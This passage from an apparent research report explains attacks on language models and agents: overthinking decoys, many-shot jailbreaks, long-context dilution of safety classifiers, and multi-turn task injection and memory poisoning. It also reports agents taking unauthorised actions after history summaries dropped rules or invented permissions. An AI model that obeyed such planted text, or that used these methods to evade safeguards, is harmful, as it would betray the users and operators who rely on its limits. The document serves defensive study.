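If a decoy makes the reasoning five times as long, as it did for Claude 3.7 on FreshQA, the cost rises to $25,000. The extra $20,000 is a rough estimate, because the factor comes from an older model and decoys seem to add tokens rather than multiply them. Fable 5 used about 3,900 tokens in total under attack. If the decoy added no more than that to each request, the extra cost would be at most $19,500, which is close to the first estimate.

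To cause this much damage, the attacker has to plant the decoy in material that the application reads 100,000 times. It might read a popular page that often, but not an obscure one.

The company that runs the application usually pays for the extra reasoning, because many users have free access or a flat subscription. Developers who connect a coding agent to their own API account pay for it themselves. Users on a subscription wait longer, or may reach their usage limit sooner. If the reasoning uses up the output limit, the customer may pay for an empty response.

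When an attacker submits time-consuming questions to a model provider's own free chatbot, the provider pays for the computation, and other users may have to wait while the attack occupies the provider's computers. Direct attacks therefore make the most financial sense against free or flat-rate services, because an attacker who uses a paid API has to pay for the tokens.

### When a delay becomes a physical hazard

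A slow answer can be dangerous if a robot needs it to act. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) studied models that interpret camera images and decide what a vehicle should do. An attacker can slow these models down by putting up a sign with text on it. The most effective texts combined several demands, such as an ethical dilemma and a calculation, that conflicted with the simple driving decision the model had to make.

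Han and colleagues inserted four of these texts into 3,000 photographs of roads. The texts slowed three open models by a factor of 1.15 to 6.96, depending on the text and the model. The researchers also placed a printed sign about two metres from a camera on a robot vehicle in an office. The sign made Kimi-VL take 4.74 times as long to respond, and the other two models about twice as long.

In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to respond to a road image containing random text and 47.7 seconds to respond to one containing an attack. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 110 metres in 8.2 seconds and 660 metres in 47.7 seconds. Even 8.2 seconds is far too long for an emergency stop, so a sensible designer wouldn't rely on such a model to brake. The more realistic danger is that a vehicle acts on an outdated decision, or stops somewhere unsafe while it waits for a new one. The study measured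 response times with a stationary camera and didn't test whether the delays would cause accidents.

Slowdown attacks that work in text don't necessarily work in images. Han and colleagues put the text of four OverThink decoys into photographs and tested three models. The decoys changed two models' response times by at most 12%, but made the third take 2.4 to 3.8 times as long to respond.

### Making a model think less

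Most attacks that OpenAI tried on its o1 models succeeded less often when the models used more computation, which gives attackers a reason to shorten the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tested a "think less" attack. They started with a many-shot attack of 64 examples, enough to succeed when the model did little reasoning. They then used a prompt, found by human testers, that was meant to keep the reasoning short.

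The attack greatly reduced o1-mini's reasoning and succeeded much more often than an ordinary many-shot attack. Both effects were weaker on o1-preview. Zaremba and colleagues caution that another prompt might work better against o1-preview, so the test doesn't show that a larger model is immune.

They also checked whether the other attacks in their study had succeeded by cutting the reasoning short. Most had little effect on its length, and some made it longer. This makes the average benefit of extra compute more useful in practice, since most attacks didn't take that compute away. Even so, a developer who asks for high effort can't assume that the model will use it under attack.

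Some attackers may be able to make a model skip its reasoning altogether. Zhu and colleagues cite work on an "unthinking vulnerability", in which an attacker does this by manipulating the structured format of the input.

### Why the longest chains can be the least safe

Zaremba and colleagues also found that, within every compute setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on average in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in cases with reasoning of median length. They call this "nerd sniping". The model appeared to get stuck in unproductive loops, and they suggest that an attacker could cause this deliberately.

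The finding does not necessarily contradict the benefit of more compute, which is measured across attacks in general when the developer raises the setting. The finding compares successful and failed attacks at a given setting, and the cases with long reasoning may have been harder from the start.

Some invented numbers show how both results can hold. Suppose that at one setting the model spends 1,000 tokens on an easy case and fails 2% of the time, but spends 5,000 on a hard case and fails 20% of the time. At a higher setting it spends twice as long on both and fails half as often:

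| Setting | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1,000 tokens, 2% fail | 5,000 tokens, 20% fail |
| Higher | 2,000 tokens, 1% fail | 10,000 tokens, 10% fail |

The longer chains fail ten times as often at each setting, yet more compute makes both kinds of case safer.

The data don't show whether the long chains caused any of the failures. Researchers could test this by running the same attacked prompt many times and comparing the longer chains with the shorter ones, which would keep the difficulty constant. The nearest evidence comes from Ri and colleagues, who found that forcing models to reason for longer made little difference to their compliance. This suggests that length alone isn't the main problem, but their experiment didn't include inputs designed to trap a model in a loop.

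### Limits, filters and alarms

The most direct defence against overthinking is a limit on reasoning tokens. In the cost example, a limit of 2,000 tokens per request would cap the total bill at $10,000, however effective the decoy. It would also cut off legitimate requests that need more tokens.

Lowering the effort setting also limits reasoning, though less strictly. With the decoy in place, o1 used 4,940 tokens at low effort and 10,180 at high effort, but the attack still increased reasoning by a factor of about 14 at low effort and 13 at high. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the effort from the user's question alone, because a retrieved page could otherwise push the application towards a higher setting. Agents also need a limit on tool calls, since a cap on each response doesn't stop a long series of short responses.

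Filters try to remove the decoy before the model reads it. In Kumar and colleagues' test, three commercial or open guardrails (Lakera, GA Guard and Llama Guard) flagged none of the OverThink attacks, probably because a mathematics puzzle isn't harmful in itself. The researchers had more success when another model filtered the retrieved text for relevance or paraphrased it. They tested both methods on reasoning problems from the MuSR benchmark, using the generic decoy and one tailored to the text.

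| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

Paraphrasing removed most of the extra reasoning in both cases, although Kumar and colleagues call the defences largely ineffective. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy, especially with the tailored decoy, which ties the puzzle to facts that the model needs. The accuracy figures are hard to trust, though, because an undefended attack is unlikely to have raised accuracy from 60% to 100%. The tests of the defences used only attacked documents, so they don't show how much accuracy an application would lose on ordinary ones.

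Rewriting every input requires an extra model call. Zhu and colleagues warn that this could cost a large service as much as the attack itself, but they don't measure the cost. An application that uses the same pages repeatedly could reduce the expense by rewriting each page once and storing the result.

Storing and reusing answers, or caching, can also limit the damage. If the 100,000 requests in the cost example consisted of 5,000 different questions, each asked 20 times, the application would pay for the decoy only 5,000 times, and the extra cost would fall from $20,000 to $1,000. Caching doesn't help when every request is different, as in most coding work, or when the attacker keeps writing new questions.

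An alarm can flag reasoning of unusual length. Zaremba and colleagues point out that it could also catch attacks that make a model think too little, because developers can see when a model has used very little compute. Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult because normal length varies by task. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, o3 normally used 757 tokens on a simple programming problem and 10,469 on a competition mathematics problem. Under attack, it used 1,928 on the programming problem, which an alarm would miss if its threshold were high enough to allow normal reasoning on the mathematics problem.

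The content of the reasoning may give an earlier warning. Han and colleagues scored the first 32 tokens of each response for words typical of overthinking, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) proposes RADAR, which uses the model's attention to distinguish useful reflection from excessive or repetitive reasoning. It needs access to the model's internals, so most API customers couldn't run it themselves. Many other methods can shorten reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues note that most are designed to save money in ordinary use and don't account for an attacker.

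### When the limit helps the attacker

A token limit limits spending, but it can also have the same effect as an attack that makes a model think too little. Suppose a web page contains a decoy problem that takes 3,000 tokens to solve, followed by an instruction to forward the user's emails. If the application forces an answer after 2,000 tokens, the model may have to act before it has considered whether to follow the instruction.

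Zaremba and colleagues saw something similar when their automated attacker found a "distraction attack", which uses up the model's reasoning on matters unrelated to the safety rules. They give no separate success rate for it. But a very tight limit on reasoning can clearly make a model more vulnerable too. In Wu and colleagues' tests, QwQ-32B answered far more injected questions at the smallest reasoning budget than at the largest.

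Limits can still be part of a good defence. Liu and colleagues' guard against puzzle-based jailbreaks, for example, combines a limit with other measures.

Forcing an answer when the model reaches the limit is risky if the model has read untrusted text or can take actions with consequences. The application could instead stop without acting, which prevents a rushed decision but lets the attacker block the service. For robots, Han and colleagues propose switching to a smaller model or a simpler decision procedure before time runs out. They haven't tested this, and the fallback would have to withstand the same sign.

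## Why does a longer context window help an attacker?

A longer context window lets people give a model more text, including more examples of what they want it to do. If a prompt lists some English words with their French translations, a language model will usually translate the next English word into French, even without an instruction. This is called in-context learning, because the model picks up the pattern from its input while its weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same.

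An attacker can use the same ability to teach bad behaviour. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The prompt can contain hundreds of these examples, or shots, and ends with the question the attacker wants answered. OpenAI's many-shot tests of o1 used a later version of this attack.

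The attack had only recently become practical, as context windows grew. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some held a million or more by April 2024.

### Hundreds of bad examples

Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write the harmful questions and answers. They shuffled them, laid them out as a conversation and sent everything as a single prompt. The table shows how often Claude 2.0 then gave a harmful reply.

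| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The success rate hadn't levelled off even with the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. The researchers also asked five models yes-or-no questions that test for psychopathic traits. With about 128 examples, all five, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time.

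Someone who wants instructions for a weapon probably can't supply real examples of such instructions, but examples on other subjects may be enough. Claude 2.0 produced deceptive content about as often after a mix of examples from every category except deception as it did after examples of deception, though it produced none after examples of discrimination alone.

Attackers don't need the real role tags either. When the researchers replaced the "user" and "assistant" labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange", the model's activations for the new labels came to resemble those for the real ones within the first few examples.

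### What doubling the examples does

The attack's effectiveness follows a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful reply, and E means the average over many questions. The left side is the negative log-likelihood, which falls towards 0 as the harmful reply becomes more likely. On the right, n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, α determines how quickly the value falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the floor that the value approaches. If K is 0, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, with an intercept that depends on C and a slope that depends on α.

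Doubling the number of examples multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). Suppose C is 4, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With 16 examples, the negative log-likelihood is 4/√16 = 1, which is a probability of about 37%. With 32 examples, the negative log-likelihood falls to 0.71 and the probability rises to 49%. With 64, the negative log-likelihood is 0.5 and the probability is 61%.

These percentages make sense for short replies such as "yes". The exact wording of a long reply is always very unlikely, so its negative log-likelihood can be in the hundreds. But the measure still shows whether an attack is becoming more effective before any harmful replies appear, and researchers can use it to estimate how long a prompt would need to be for the attack to work.

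Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned six harmless tasks from examples. They also analyzed a simplified model in which one part of the network averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, random differences between them cancel out, and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. A power law could therefore arise this way, but they didn't test whether real models work like this.

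If models learn from harmful and harmless examples through the same process, developers may struggle to stop the attack without making models worse at learning from the harmless ones. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples, so they needed fewer before giving harmful replies.

### Why the slope matters more than the intercept

A defence can raise the intercept, so that the attack starts with a lower chance of success, or flatten the slope, so that each extra example helps less. The table shows the probability of a harmful reply in the invented example, again with K at 0.

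| | 1 example | 16 examples | 256 examples | 3,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended (C = 4, α = 0.5) | 1.8% | 37% | 78% | 93% |
| Higher intercept (C = 8, α = 0.5) | 0.03% | 14% | 61% | 86% |
| Flatter slope (C = 4, α = 0.1) | 1.8% | 4.8% | 10% | 17% |

The higher intercept looks much better in a test with one example, but the attacker can return to 37% by using 64 examples instead of 16. That is four times as many, and a window that grows from 200,000 tokens to a million has room for five times as many. With the flatter slope, the attacker would need about a million examples to reach 37%, and a million tokens would hold only about 3,000 examples of the length Anil and colleagues used.

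Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the intercept but left the slope about the same. They then trained models to give harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples, and tested them on attacks with up to 30. They tried supervised training, in which a model imitates good replies, and reinforcement learning, and both raised only the intercept. Anthropic wrote that this "merely delayed the jailbreak". An attacker can also lower the intercept by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

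Raising K would work too, since the harmful reply could then never become likely, but training didn't noticeably change K.

Changing the prompt worked better. Putting a warning about jailbreaks before and after the user's text cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Adding 20 examples of refusals at the start cut it only to 54%. The researchers didn't measure how the warnings affected ordinary requests, and nobody revised the attack to get around them.

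### Can training flatten the slope?

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports that the attack can be mitigated. Panickssery also worked on the original study of the attack. The pair fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations, number puzzles and many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal. They also tested input sanitising, in which software removes the real role tags from the user's text, so the attacker has to invent new ones. Half of the attacks in the training data used invented tags.

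On three of four test sets, fine-tuning reduced the slope to about zero or slightly reversed it, so further examples no longer made the harmful reply more likely. Fine-tuning also raised the share of replies that two AI judges considered appropriate. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, that share rose from 3–4% to 97–100%. On three sets of harmful questions, it rose from 54–79% to 96–99%.

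Sanitising alone made nearly all replies to the harmful questions appropriate, but fewer than half of the replies to the insult prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitising helped partly because the model was too small to make sense of unfamiliar tags. Larger models may learn the tags, as Claude 2.0 did.

The fine-tuned model learned a harmless task from examples as well as before, and it refused fewer harmless requests. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies more often.

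Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from the earlier one because they included invented tags in the training data. Attack length may also explain the difference. Their training attacks had up to 65 examples and their tests stopped at 48, while Anil and colleagues tested attacks three times as long as those in their training data. The newer study therefore shows that the defence works on new questions, but it didn't test attacks longer than those used in training.

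The slope stayed negative on the fourth test set even with both defences. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that harmful replies would start there at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. That is four times the length they could test, but only about 3% of a million-token window.

### Does the attack still work on current models?

Adding examples doesn't always help the attacker. *PANDAS* (2025) tested an improved version of the attack on five open models and reports no consistent gain from more examples. The models were small and may not have made good use of long inputs. Developers may also have trained them against attacks of a particular length, which could make success rise and fall as the number of examples grows.

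The closest evidence on frontier models comes from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which tested combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques in July 2026. One of these techniques inserts fake earlier turns in which the model has already complied. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Of 500 expert-guided combinations, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5, 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

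Timm and colleagues planted only a few turns, not thousands of examples, and didn't measure how success changed with the number of turns. The results suggest that the best-defended models resist the short form of the attack. It isn't known whether their developers have flattened the slope or only raised the intercept. Outsiders can measure the slope directly only if a provider reveals the model's probabilities, and Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google's models because Google didn't reveal them.

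### When the added text is harmless

Long prompts can weaken refusals even when they contain no harmful examples. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and then asked one of 50 clearly harmful questions. They tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

In tests that varied the number of examples in a prompt of a given length, the attack's success depended mainly on the length. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Meaningless filler text also worked, as did one example repeated hundreds of times.

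However, most of these prompts also contained an instruction to play a malicious role. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, although harmful replies rose near the maximum length. The filler may therefore have strengthened a jailbreak already in the prompt. Attack success typically peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

Safety training may explain why harmless examples worked so well. Before Llama 3.1 8B was trained to follow instructions and refuse requests, harmful examples were effective and harmless ones weren't. After that training, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but more vulnerable to harmless ones.

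In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that puts a harmful request at the start of a prompt and follows it with thousands of tokens of harmless text on the same topic. A small model can produce this text. The table shows the share of 80 HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | Many-shot jailbreaking |
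|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 50.0% |

The attack more than doubled the success rate on Llama, but on Gemini only about five more requests succeeded. Mistral refused less often as the text grew longer, but the attack's success rate fell slightly because Mistral also became worse at carrying out the requests. A longer context can make a model both less likely to refuse and less capable, so it helps an attacker only if refusals weaken faster than abilities.

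Content mattered as well as length. On Llama, irrelevant web code had much less effect than writing on the topic of the request. Shah and colleagues suggest that models give little attention to irrelevant text, so it doesn't draw attention away from the request. Alternatively, educational passages may make a request look more legitimate. The result conflicts with tests by Kim and colleagues in which meaningless filler worked, unless the malicious role explains that success.

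### Where the request goes

Shah and colleagues also varied the position of the request within a 20,000-token prompt. As the request moved from the beginning to the end, Llama gave steadily fewer harmful replies and refused more often. The attack also worked best on Qwen with the request at the beginning. When the request was near the middle, Qwen refused least often but gave the fewest harmful replies, apparently because it overlooked the request. A browser agent running GPT-4o was also easier to attack when the harmful goal came at the start.

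One explanation from Shah and colleagues is that refusals in safety training usually come straight after the request, while their attack puts thousands of tokens between the request and the answer. Puzzle-based hijacking puts the request at the end of the prompt, but the model's reasoning creates a similar gap before the answer.

Shah and colleagues recommend that applications put the user's request after any long document. This is easy to do, but it depends on the application being able to identify which part is the request. An attacker who writes the whole prompt can put a harmful request at the start and a harmless one at the end.

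### Longer prompts or more attempts?

An attacker with a fixed budget can send many short prompts or a few long ones. Shah and colleagues compared the two by counting the tokens that the target model has to read. If the budget is B tokens, the request takes about 100 tokens and the harmless text takes L, then

number of attempts N = B / (100 + L).

The researchers estimated each request's success rate p from 100 runs at each length, used 1 − (1 − p)^N to calculate the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts, and averaged the results.

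At every token budget tested, adding some harmless text to each attempt worked better than adding none. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the best amount was about 1,000 tokens per attempt, which allows nine attempts instead of 100. With 50,000 tokens, it was about 10,000 per attempt, which allows only about five attempts instead of 500.

The comparison leaves out the cost of writing the harmless text. This omission is reasonable if the attacker can reuse the text or take it from existing sources, but tailoring it to each request adds to the cost. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success predictably, following a separate power law described in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024).

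### Separating length from dilution

Surrounding a harmful passage with harmless text makes the input longer and the harmful part a smaller share of it. *LongGuard* separates these two effects for safety classifiers, the models that check text for harmful content. The researchers placed unsafe passages in inputs of 256 to about 32,000 words and filled the rest with either harmless Wikipedia text or copies of the unsafe passage. The copies made the input longer without diluting the harmful content.

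| Rest of the input | Detected in 256 words | Detected in 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | 76% | 25% |
| Copies of the unsafe passage | 85% | 68% |

Detection fell by 51 points with harmless text and by 18 with copies, which suggests that dilution caused about two thirds of the loss. The loss varied widely by classifier, with WildGuard's detection rate falling from 86% to almost zero and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b from 84% to 69%.

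If dilution is the main problem, checking long inputs in smaller pieces should help, because a harmful passage then makes up more of the text being checked. This approach improved the average performance of six classifiers by 22% across five benchmarks. But it could miss the scattered requests that Fu and colleagues tested, because each piece might contain too little of the request to look harmful.

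### Agents with very long contexts

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured refusals in much longer contexts. They gave agents harmful and harmless tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, along with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, usually random tokens placed after the task.

The effect on refusals differed between models. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the study's abstract, but by only about half according to the results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

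Grok refused less often at 200,000 tokens, but this didn't make it more useful to an attacker because it failed even the harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its performance on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%, so the extra refusals may have come from confusion more than caution. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than at 200,000 but was even less capable.

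Random padding tokens are a poor imitation of the documents and tool results that fill a real agent's context. GPT-4.1-nano performed better when the padding was fiction or Wikipedia articles, and worst when it was descriptions of other tasks. Both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok performed better when the padding came before the task, which is closer to how an agent's context grows between requests.

A refusal may also come too late. In a small share of the refused tasks, the agent began work before it refused, so it might already have gathered information or sent requests to other services. Shah and colleagues report early tests in which OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly, but was more likely to comply when the same request appeared within a long history of earlier steps.

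## Are agents easier to hijack on longer tasks?

Suppose that an office manager asks an agent to prepare for a meeting with a supplier and tells it never to send the company's prices to outsiders. The agent takes ten steps:

1. It reads the meeting invitation.
2. It searches the inbox for earlier messages from the supplier.
3. It opens the contract.
4. It reads the supplier's website.
5. It opens the company's own price comparison.
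6. It reads a market report that the supplier has shared.
7. It checks the calendar.
8. It writes a briefing.
9. It emails the briefing to two colleagues.
10. It books a room.

An attacker wants the price comparison. At steps 1, 2, 4 and 6, the agent reads text that an outsider could have written. Each of these steps gives the attacker a chance to hijack the agent, and a longer task usually has more such steps.

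A longer task also lets the attacker split the instructions for the theft across several passages that each look harmless. The attacker could write on the website that a quotation requires a reference number, connect that number to the price comparison in an email, and supply an address in the market report.

Finally, malicious text can keep affecting an agent after the text is no longer in its context. If software condenses the history after step 6, the summary might omit the manager's rule or wrongly state that the manager approved sending the prices. An agent with long-term memory might store a planted "preference" and act on it weeks later, before the next meeting.

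### Attacks spread over many turns

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested attacks that unfold over several turns. Their benchmark has 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, such as an office workspace and an online shop, and covers five kinds of attack:

- **Intent hijacking:** a malicious user persuades the agent to do something forbidden, over up to 7 turns.
- **Tool chaining:** a malicious user asks for a series of tool calls that look harmless individually, over up to 20 turns.
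- **Objective drifting:** planted text gradually changes the agent's goal, over up to 15 turns. In one example, biased product descriptions led a shopping agent with instructions to save money to buy a $49.99 shirt instead of a $13.71 one.
- **Task injection:** planted text leads the agent from the user's task to the attacker's through plausible intermediate steps, over up to 5 turns.
- **Memory poisoning:** planted text enters the agent's long-term memory and influences a later task, over up to 12 turns.

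One model plans each attack, and another writes the messages or planted text and revises them based on how the agent reacts. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attack fully succeeded.

| Agent's model | Intent hijacking | Tool chaining | Objective drifting | Task injection | Memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 67.4% | 86.6% | 34.6% |
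| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.2% | 79.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 15.8% | 43.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 27.2% | 73.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 38.8% |

Tool chaining worked at least 73% of the time on every model, including Claude, which resisted all the task injections. Jiang and colleagues suggest that safety training helps Claude resist direct persuasion but can't help much when each requested action is harmless. In both tool chaining and intent hijacking, though, the attacker is the agent's own user. The office example is closer to task injection, where success ranged from 0% to 93%. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

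In one task injection, the user asked the agent to read a web page. Text on the page said the agent first needed two internal codes and directed it to a colleague's inbox and a second website. One of the codes was in the inbox, presented as part of a company policy. The second website showed a fake error message, and the supposed fix was to invite an outsider to the company's Slack workspace.

Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could use more turns. The success rate of task injection on GPT-4o rose from 0% with no turns to about 80% with five, and on Qwen-3 it reached about 90% by three. Extra rounds of optimising the attack text brought smaller gains, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that turns matter more than optimisation. However, the comparison is uneven. An attacker with no turns can't attack at all, so part of the rise comes simply from allowing an attack.

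They also compared task injection with a single planted message that told the agent to do the attacker's task first. Task injection raised the attack success rate from 51% to 87% on Llama-3.1, from 63% to 80% on GPT-4o and from 2% to 22% on GPT-5.1, but only from 41% to 43% on Gemini. Claude resisted both attacks. The gains can't be credited to the extra turns alone, because the attacker could also revise the longer attack up to five times after seeing the agent's actions and reasoning, and the published example uses fake role tags like those in the spoofing attacks described earlier.

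### Why defences against single injections struggle

Many defences examine one message at a time. Llama Guard, a classifier that looks for harmful prompts, lowered the success of intent hijacking by less than 5 points on every model, and not at all on Gemini. If the attacker builds up a false context over several turns, each message can look reasonable to a classifier.

Reminding the agent to behave safely was more effective against intent hijacking, but tool chaining still succeeded 58% to 82% of the time. The reminder is to watch for unsafe actions, and a tool chain may contain none until its last step.

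Another defence repeats the user's request in every round to keep the agent focused on it. On Qwen-3, task injection succeeded 95% of the time with this defence and 93% without it. This makes sense if the agent treats the planted steps as necessary for the user's task, because repeating the request then also reinforces those steps.

A detector that scans tool results for malicious instructions did much better, cutting the success rate of task injection from 93% to 7% on Qwen-3 and from 80% to 13% on GPT-4o. Dividing the attack into steps didn't hide it, since each planted passage still had to contain an instruction. The detector was weaker against memory poisoning, which still succeeded in 31% to 55% of cases. A false preference can read like an ordinary note and contain no instruction to detect.

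### Attacks that continue across sessions

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested attacks that continue over several sessions. The agents used working tools in isolated containers, where files, memories and installed skills persisted between sessions. In the early sessions, a malicious user planted something, such as a false memory or a harmful skill. In a later session, an innocent-looking request triggered it. Experts wrote 31 of these attack chains, and an attacking model generated another 46 from the benchmark's single-session attacks.

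Claude Opus 4.6 judged every run from the full record of the agent's actions, scoring both the outcome and whether the agent had recognised the attack. The table compares these chains with 46 single-session attacks by malicious users.

| Agent's model | Unsafe outcomes, one session | Unsafe outcomes, several sessions | Attacks recognised, one session | Attacks recognised, several sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
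| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3% | 24.7% | 69.6% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.7% | 27.3% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.6% | 41.6% | 65.2% | 57.2% |
| GLM-5 | 30.4% | 44.2% | 65.2% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 28.3% | 49.4% | 65.2% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 45.7% | 50.6% | 52.2% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.9% | 50.7% | 67.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 39.1% | 61.0% | 45.7% | 16.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.0% | 62.3% | 50.0% | 33.8% |
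| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.3% | 62.4% | 52.2% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 43.5% | 67.5% | 52.2% | 22.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 50.0% | 74.0% | 32.6% | 3.9% |

The average rate of unsafe outcomes rose from 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues conclude that agents are much better at judging isolated unsafe instructions than at recognising an attack made up of plausible steps. The fall in recognition supports this conclusion, especially for the smaller models.

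The results for Opus 4.6 show that this weakness isn't inevitable. It recognised more of the multi-session attacks and had slightly fewer unsafe outcomes, although the 4-point difference is well within the margin of error for 46 tasks. Opus 4.6 also judged its own runs.

The two sets contain different attacks, so the table doesn't show what happens when the same attack is spread over more sessions. The expert-written chains may simply be harder to resist.

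### Poisoned memory

Li and colleagues also ran 104 tasks in which the agent's memory was already poisoned. Each memory contained a hidden rule that linked an ordinary phrase to a harmful action, so an innocent user could trigger the action by accident. For example, a request to follow the user's "standard performance testing procedure" could trigger a command that damages the system.

Opus 4.6 had unsafe outcomes in 3.8% of these tasks, Qwen3.6-Plus in 26.0%, GPT-5.4 in 38.5% and GLM-4.7-Flash in 67.3%. The average across the 12 models was 42%, compared with 9% when the harmful instructions were in emails, web pages and other outside material. The harmful goals differed between the two sets, but the size of the gap suggests that agents are much more likely to act on text once it is in their own memory.

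Because the memory started out poisoned, the experiment covers only the last part of a real attack. For an attack to succeed from the beginning,

chance of success = P(agent stores the text) × P(agent retrieves it later) × P(agent acts on it).

If the agent stored the text half the time, later retrieved it half the time, and acted on it 38.5% of the time once retrieved, the attack would succeed about 10% of the time. But a stored rule can be retrieved repeatedly, so storing it once may give the attacker many attempts. AgentLAB's memory attacks include the storage stage, because the attacker has to write text that the memory system will save as a preference.

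### What summaries leave out and add

Agents also pass information to themselves when they condense a long history. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI replace the full history with a summary, and each new summary builds on the last. Anything one summary omits is therefore missing from later ones, unless the agent comes across it again.

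*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether an agent still follows a rule after having its history summarized. The agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, did enough other work to trigger a summary, and then received a request that broke the rule. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After a summary, they did so in 30% of runs. The violation rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it dropped the rule.

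The length of the history doesn't explain this result. GLM-5.1 always followed the rule when given a full history of 5,900 tokens that included it. When given a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced violations to 0%.

Summarising caused no violations when the rule was in the system message, which the software preserved, but it raised violations by 50 points when the rule came from the user, as the manager's rule about prices would. Summarising also led models to break company-specific rules much more often than widely shared ones, such as not revealing someone's social security number, which models tend to follow without being told. Chen used very short summaries, and violations were less common with longer ones.

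An attacker can try to make the agent forget a rule by planting text that tells the summariser to omit the rule. A fixed version of this attack led to violations in 28% of runs on average, no more than ordinary summarising did. An optimised version worked on every model. On one model, violations rose from 0% with the fixed version to 65% with the optimised one.

Summaries can also add permissions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) studied this without an attacker and found false permissions in 14 of 1,094 summaries by gpt-oss-20b and 1 of 1,044 by Qwen3-8B. These are minimum figures, because only summaries flagged by software got a closer check.

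Such errors are rare, but they can change what the agent does next. Chu restarted agents from the same point with the false permission either left in or replaced by neutral text. Replacing it cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set, the reduction was smaller, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

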